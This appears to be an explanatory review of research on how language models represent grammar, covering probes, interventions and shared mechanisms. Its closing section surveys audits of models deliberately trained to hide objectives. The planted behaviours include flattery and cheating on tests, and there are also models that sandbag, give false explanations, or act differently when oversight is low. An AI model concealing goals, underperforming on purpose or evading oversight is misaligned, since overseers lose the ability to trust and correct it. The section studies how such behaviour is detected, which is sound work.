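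The probe results explained very little of the difference between models. Adjusted R², an estimate of the share of variation explained, was 0.049 for the structural probe, 0.035 for a variant of it and −0.033 for the third probe. None of these relationships was statistically significant. Reflexive agreement was the only individual phenomenon significantly related to probe results, and only for two of the three probes.

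A control makes even that exception doubtful. The researchers trained another probe to recover how similar words are in meaning regardless of context. This similarity should have no bearing on grammar, but the probe's results significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms.

Agarwal and colleagues also looked at individual sentences. In a pair that tests subject–verb agreement, the link between subject and verb should matter most, so a model should tend to get the pair right when the probe finds that link. They checked four difficult paradigms. In three of them, for most models, either the probe or the model succeeded while the other failed on 40% to 60% of pairs, about as often as two coin tosses would differ.

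Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probe results do "not at all" predict accuracy, but the comparison between models doesn't support so strong a claim. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of 0.28, and with only 32 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.57. Many of the models also come from the same few families, which adds to the uncertainty. The sentence-level mismatches are better evidence because each paradigm has 1,000 pairs. Even so, the probes test for only one kind of tree, and a model could represent sentence structure in some other form.

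The wider literature has a similar mismatch. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer models. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, with little difference between phenomena. Behavioural tests, however, find that models handle agreement much better than, say, quantifiers. A successful probe therefore does little to predict which constructions a model will get wrong. Graichen and colleagues acknowledge that publication bias may also account for part of the 85%. They found that only 19% of studies used interventions.

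### Probes for grammaticality

In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained probes to judge whole sentences, separating acceptable from unacceptable ones in minimal pairs. They compared the probes with sentence probabilities and direct questions, using versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. On English, Chinese and German grammar, the probes generally did best and direct questions worst. For syntax, the probes averaged 97 out of 100 and direct questions 56.1. The researchers suggest treating the probe's score as a reliable measure of what a model knows.

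That gives the probe too much credit, because it was trained on labelled examples of the contrasts in the test, while sentence probabilities involve no such training. He and colleagues include a control that replaces each sentence's activations with a fixed list of random numbers. A probe could do well on these only by recognising repeated sentences. But the random numbers carry no information about the words, so the control can't detect a probe that has learned a surface pattern, such as the "agree with the first noun" rule that solves BLiMP's subject–verb paradigms.

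Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, set a harder test. They fitted their probe to the sentences from a linguistics journal and textbook that Vázquez Martínez's group recommended, then tested it on BLiMP. Their probe is also very simple:

direction = average activations of grammatical sentences − average activations of ungrammatical ones

The probe centres the activations on zero, then classifies a new sentence as grammatical if its activations point more along this direction than against it. The researchers counted the probe as successful on a paradigm if it beat one fitted to shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. Across 25 models, it succeeded on 13% of BLiMP's paradigms in the smallest (14 million parameters) and 94% in the largest (14 billion).

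Li and Kim tested whether the direction simply separates probable sentences from improbable ones. They refitted the probe using grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of their material and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that tracked probability should then have failed, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. In another check, probes detected no signal at the word just before a sentence became ungrammatical.

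Li and Kim's probe judges sentences one at a time, so it bears on the dispute about whether a model can recognise a bad sentence without seeing a better version of it. Its success is good evidence that activations contain information about grammar beyond the sentence's probability. But the probes still make many errors, averaging about 67% accuracy in English even in the five models with the strongest signals.

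When Li and Kim used the probe to compare the two sentences in a pair, it was up to 13.4 points worse than sentence probability in small models and up to 6.9 points better in large ones. They suggest that some grammatical information inside a model never reaches its output. They did not test whether the output changed when they altered the activations along the probe's direction, so it remains unclear whether models use that direction.

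### German articles: a rule or memorised associations

Models usually choose the right German article, so their answers reveal little about how they choose it. The singular forms of "the" depend on gender and case:

| | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative (subject) | der | das | die |
| Accusative (direct object) | den | das | die |
| Dative (indirect object) | dem | dem | der |
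| Genitive (possessor) | des | des | der |

A model could choose a German article by working out the gender and case and applying the rule in the table, or it could have memorised which article tends to go with which words. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) uses the fact that one form can have several uses to investigate this. Suppose researchers alter a model so that it is more likely to use "der" instead of "die" for feminine subjects. If this works by making the model treat feminine nouns as masculine, the model should also become more likely to use "dem" instead of "der" in the feminine dative. If the change affects only subjects, the dative should stay the same. But if the model associates "der" directly with particular contexts, "der" may become more likely in the dative too.

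The researchers calculated how a model's weights would have to change for it to prefer the other article, and combined the results from many Wikipedia sentences into a single direction of change. They then moved the weights a small distance in that direction, keeping at least 99% of the model's score on text without articles. They tested four German and two multilingual models, with between 109 million and 3.2 billion parameters.

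In every model except Llama, the change for feminine subjects also made "der" more likely in the feminine dative and genitive, contrary to what a general gender rule would predict. Other changes also affected combinations of gender and case that they did not target. One meant to make GermanBERT replace "der" with "die" in the feminine genitive raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points there, by 1.40 in the feminine dative and by 0.66 for masculine subjects. Most effects were below one point because the researchers kept the changes small.

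Drechsel and colleagues also compared the 1,000 weights that mattered most to each change. Averaged across models, the most similar changes involving the same two articles shared 75% to 90% of these weights. In a control group of changes involving different articles, the highest overlap averaged 38.9%. They conclude that a strict rule can't fully explain the models' behaviour and that memorised associations play at least some role.

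Both results could also occur in a model that follows the rule perfectly. Such a model still has to turn "feminine dative" into the word "der", and all uses of "der" may share this last step. A change to the weights could make "der" more likely at that step and so affect its other uses. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the uses of an article share weights, but weaker evidence of memorisation. A behavioural test with invented nouns could help. If a text made such a noun's gender clear, a model that follows the rule should choose the right article in every grammatical case, while one that relies on memorised nouns should struggle.

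Drechsel and colleagues list further limits. The program that identified each article's gender and case was right on 82% of the examples they checked by hand. They also had to add a new output component to the models that read only from left to right, including Llama, so Llama's different result may not be due to its size.

### Units and mechanisms that constructions share

A model's internal mechanisms may not match the categories used in behavioural tests, such as agreement and negation, though testers often treat each category as one capability. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for the units (individual numbers in the activations) that respond most differently to the two sentences in a BLiMP pair. They did this for each of the 67 BLiMP paradigms in seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

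They first tested whether these units affect the answers. They picked the top 1% of units using half of a paradigm's pairs, set those units to zero, and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for a random 1% of units. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma 3 4B to 0.8 in DeepSeek 7B.

Different kinds of agreement shared units. For pairs of paradigms from different agreement categories, such as subject–verb and reflexive agreement, the top 1% of units overlapped by 15% to 23% on average, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The average overlap between agreement and other phenomena was 6% to 8%. No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 paradigms, so there was no sign of a general "grammar unit".

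A control weakens the interpretation somewhat. The researchers replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to this change had a 13% overlap with the agreement units, not much less than the units for different kinds of agreement overlap with each other. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any change of word. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also say that more interventions are needed to show how much the shared units matter. One such test would be to remove the units for subject–verb agreement and check whether the model gets worse at reflexives.

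Kumon and Yanaka used patching to compare mechanisms more directly. They tested seven forms of filler–gap sentence, in which a word such as "who" stands for a missing object. One form is "It was the man that the boss scared". In Pythia 1B, a small open model, the same few attention heads carried the relevant information in all seven. For the polarity items "any" and "ever", the important components varied with the context that allowed the word. The model therefore does not seem to use a single mechanism for polarity items, although BLiMP groups them as one phenomenon.

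Kumon and Yanaka then checked the result on BLiMP. Strengthening the output of three attention heads by up to half improved accuracy on most filler–gap paradigms that were not already near the maximum. This suggests that some failures occur because the mechanism is present but too weak to determine the answer. Accuracy also rose on subject–verb agreement across an attractor and on HANS, the test of word-overlap shortcuts in inference, but not noticeably on reflexives or polarity items. They suggest that the heads help the model track sentence structure in general. A tester with only the scores would have had no reason to trace errors on questions, agreement and inference to the same three heads.

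Languages can also share mechanisms. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, used minimal pairs from 15 languages to study number agreement, pronoun gender and filler–gap sentences. In four models, they learned an intervention from one language and applied it to others. For example, they could find the direction in the activations that switches an Italian verb between singular and plural, then test whether the same direction also switches a Bulgarian verb. The interventions transferred significantly better than controls, and better between languages with similar grammar. Kryvosheieva's group had found the same link to grammatical similarity by comparing units across 57 languages. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result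 alone.

### How interventions can mislead

An intervention shows that a change affects the output, but that change may never happen in normal use. Setting units to zero can disturb a model in ways largely unrelated to grammar, so Kryvosheieva's group compared the result with removing random units. They repeated the test using average values instead of zeros and again found larger falls than with random units.

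Interventions that require training also risk overfitting. Boguraev's group used distributed alignment search, which learns a single direction in the activations and swaps only the component along it. Training can settle on any direction that changes the output as intended, so the result may work only for the training sentences. When Kumon and Yanaka tested the method on filler–gap sentences with new vocabulary and a new template, its results deteriorated sharply. The results of plain patching, which requires no training, stayed consistent.

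Boguraev and colleagues repeated their tests with different answer words to address this problem. Most transfer remained significantly above the controls. They could not run this check for pronoun gender because the languages had no suitable alternative words, so the evidence for a shared mechanism is less complete there.

Boguraev and colleagues also cite problems with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Researchers name each feature after the text that activates it. The tool finds features with plausible names even in untrained models, and repeated runs on the same model can produce different features. A label such as "plural subject" is therefore a hypothesis that researchers still need to test with an intervention.

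### Audits with different levels of access

In an audit, investigators search a model for a fault without knowing what it is. Researchers can plant the fault and then compare how well investigators do with and without access to the model's internals. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a 2025 exercise at Anthropic in which four teams with different access examined a model trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. Three of the four found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, the exercise can't separate the effect of access from the effect of skill.

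AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can repeat an audit many times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to admit them. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one other tool. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

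With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools were black-box ones in which another model generated many varied prompts. One of these had the audited model continue ordinary text outside the chat format, and it raised success to 58.0%. Internal tools had mixed results that depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average change with internal tools, compared with chat alone (points) |
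|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Example conversations | Weaker | About 0 |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

A tool can lower success by distracting the agent. One internal tool pushed the model's activations towards honesty, and the model then often admitted to faults it didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and success dropped to 22.3%. In other cases, a tool produced useful evidence that the agent failed to interpret. A sparse autoencoder identified features about the input and output formats of programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent never asked about cheating. These failures are partly the agent's, so a better investigator might get more out of the same tools.

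Some individual results favour internal tools. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. For the models that had learned this from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the sparse autoencoder, and 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. Two of the black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 each.

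Sheshadri and colleagues also cite *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Behavioural testing clearly failed here, but that doesn't show that internal tools would have succeeded.

How readily a model explains its behaviour can also determine the result of such comparisons. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that black-box audits were more successful on models that more often stated their planted bias (a correlation of 0.79). Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) control for this in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as answering yes to a request only if oversight is low and logging is off. Each input had ten fields, such as the user's trust score, and each rule used one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule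 correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation.

An AI investigator saw a model's decisions on ten inputs and had to predict its decisions on others. When the model could explain its decisions correctly, asking it to do so worked at least as well as any internal tool. When its explanations were missing or false, the best internal methods raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. These methods use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each field changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders and two other kinds of internal tool gave no reliable benefit, and their readings mostly reflected which fields and values were in the input, whether or not the decision depended on them. Probes can likewise pick up information in the input that the decision doesn't depend on.

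Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add:

largest gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here *I* is the information the tool provides about the model's decision beyond the examples and any explanation. If an explanation already includes the full rule, *I* is zero and the tool can't help. If *I* is 0.005, the gain is at most five percentage points.

The comparison in Zhong and colleagues leaves out minimal pairs, the behavioural tester's best method. The ten inputs were random, so the investigator could not change one field at a time and see whether the decision changed. Doing so would provide much the same information as the gradients, using only the model's answers. Testing each of the ten fields once would take eleven queries, including one for the starting input, but could miss a field that matters only in combination with others.
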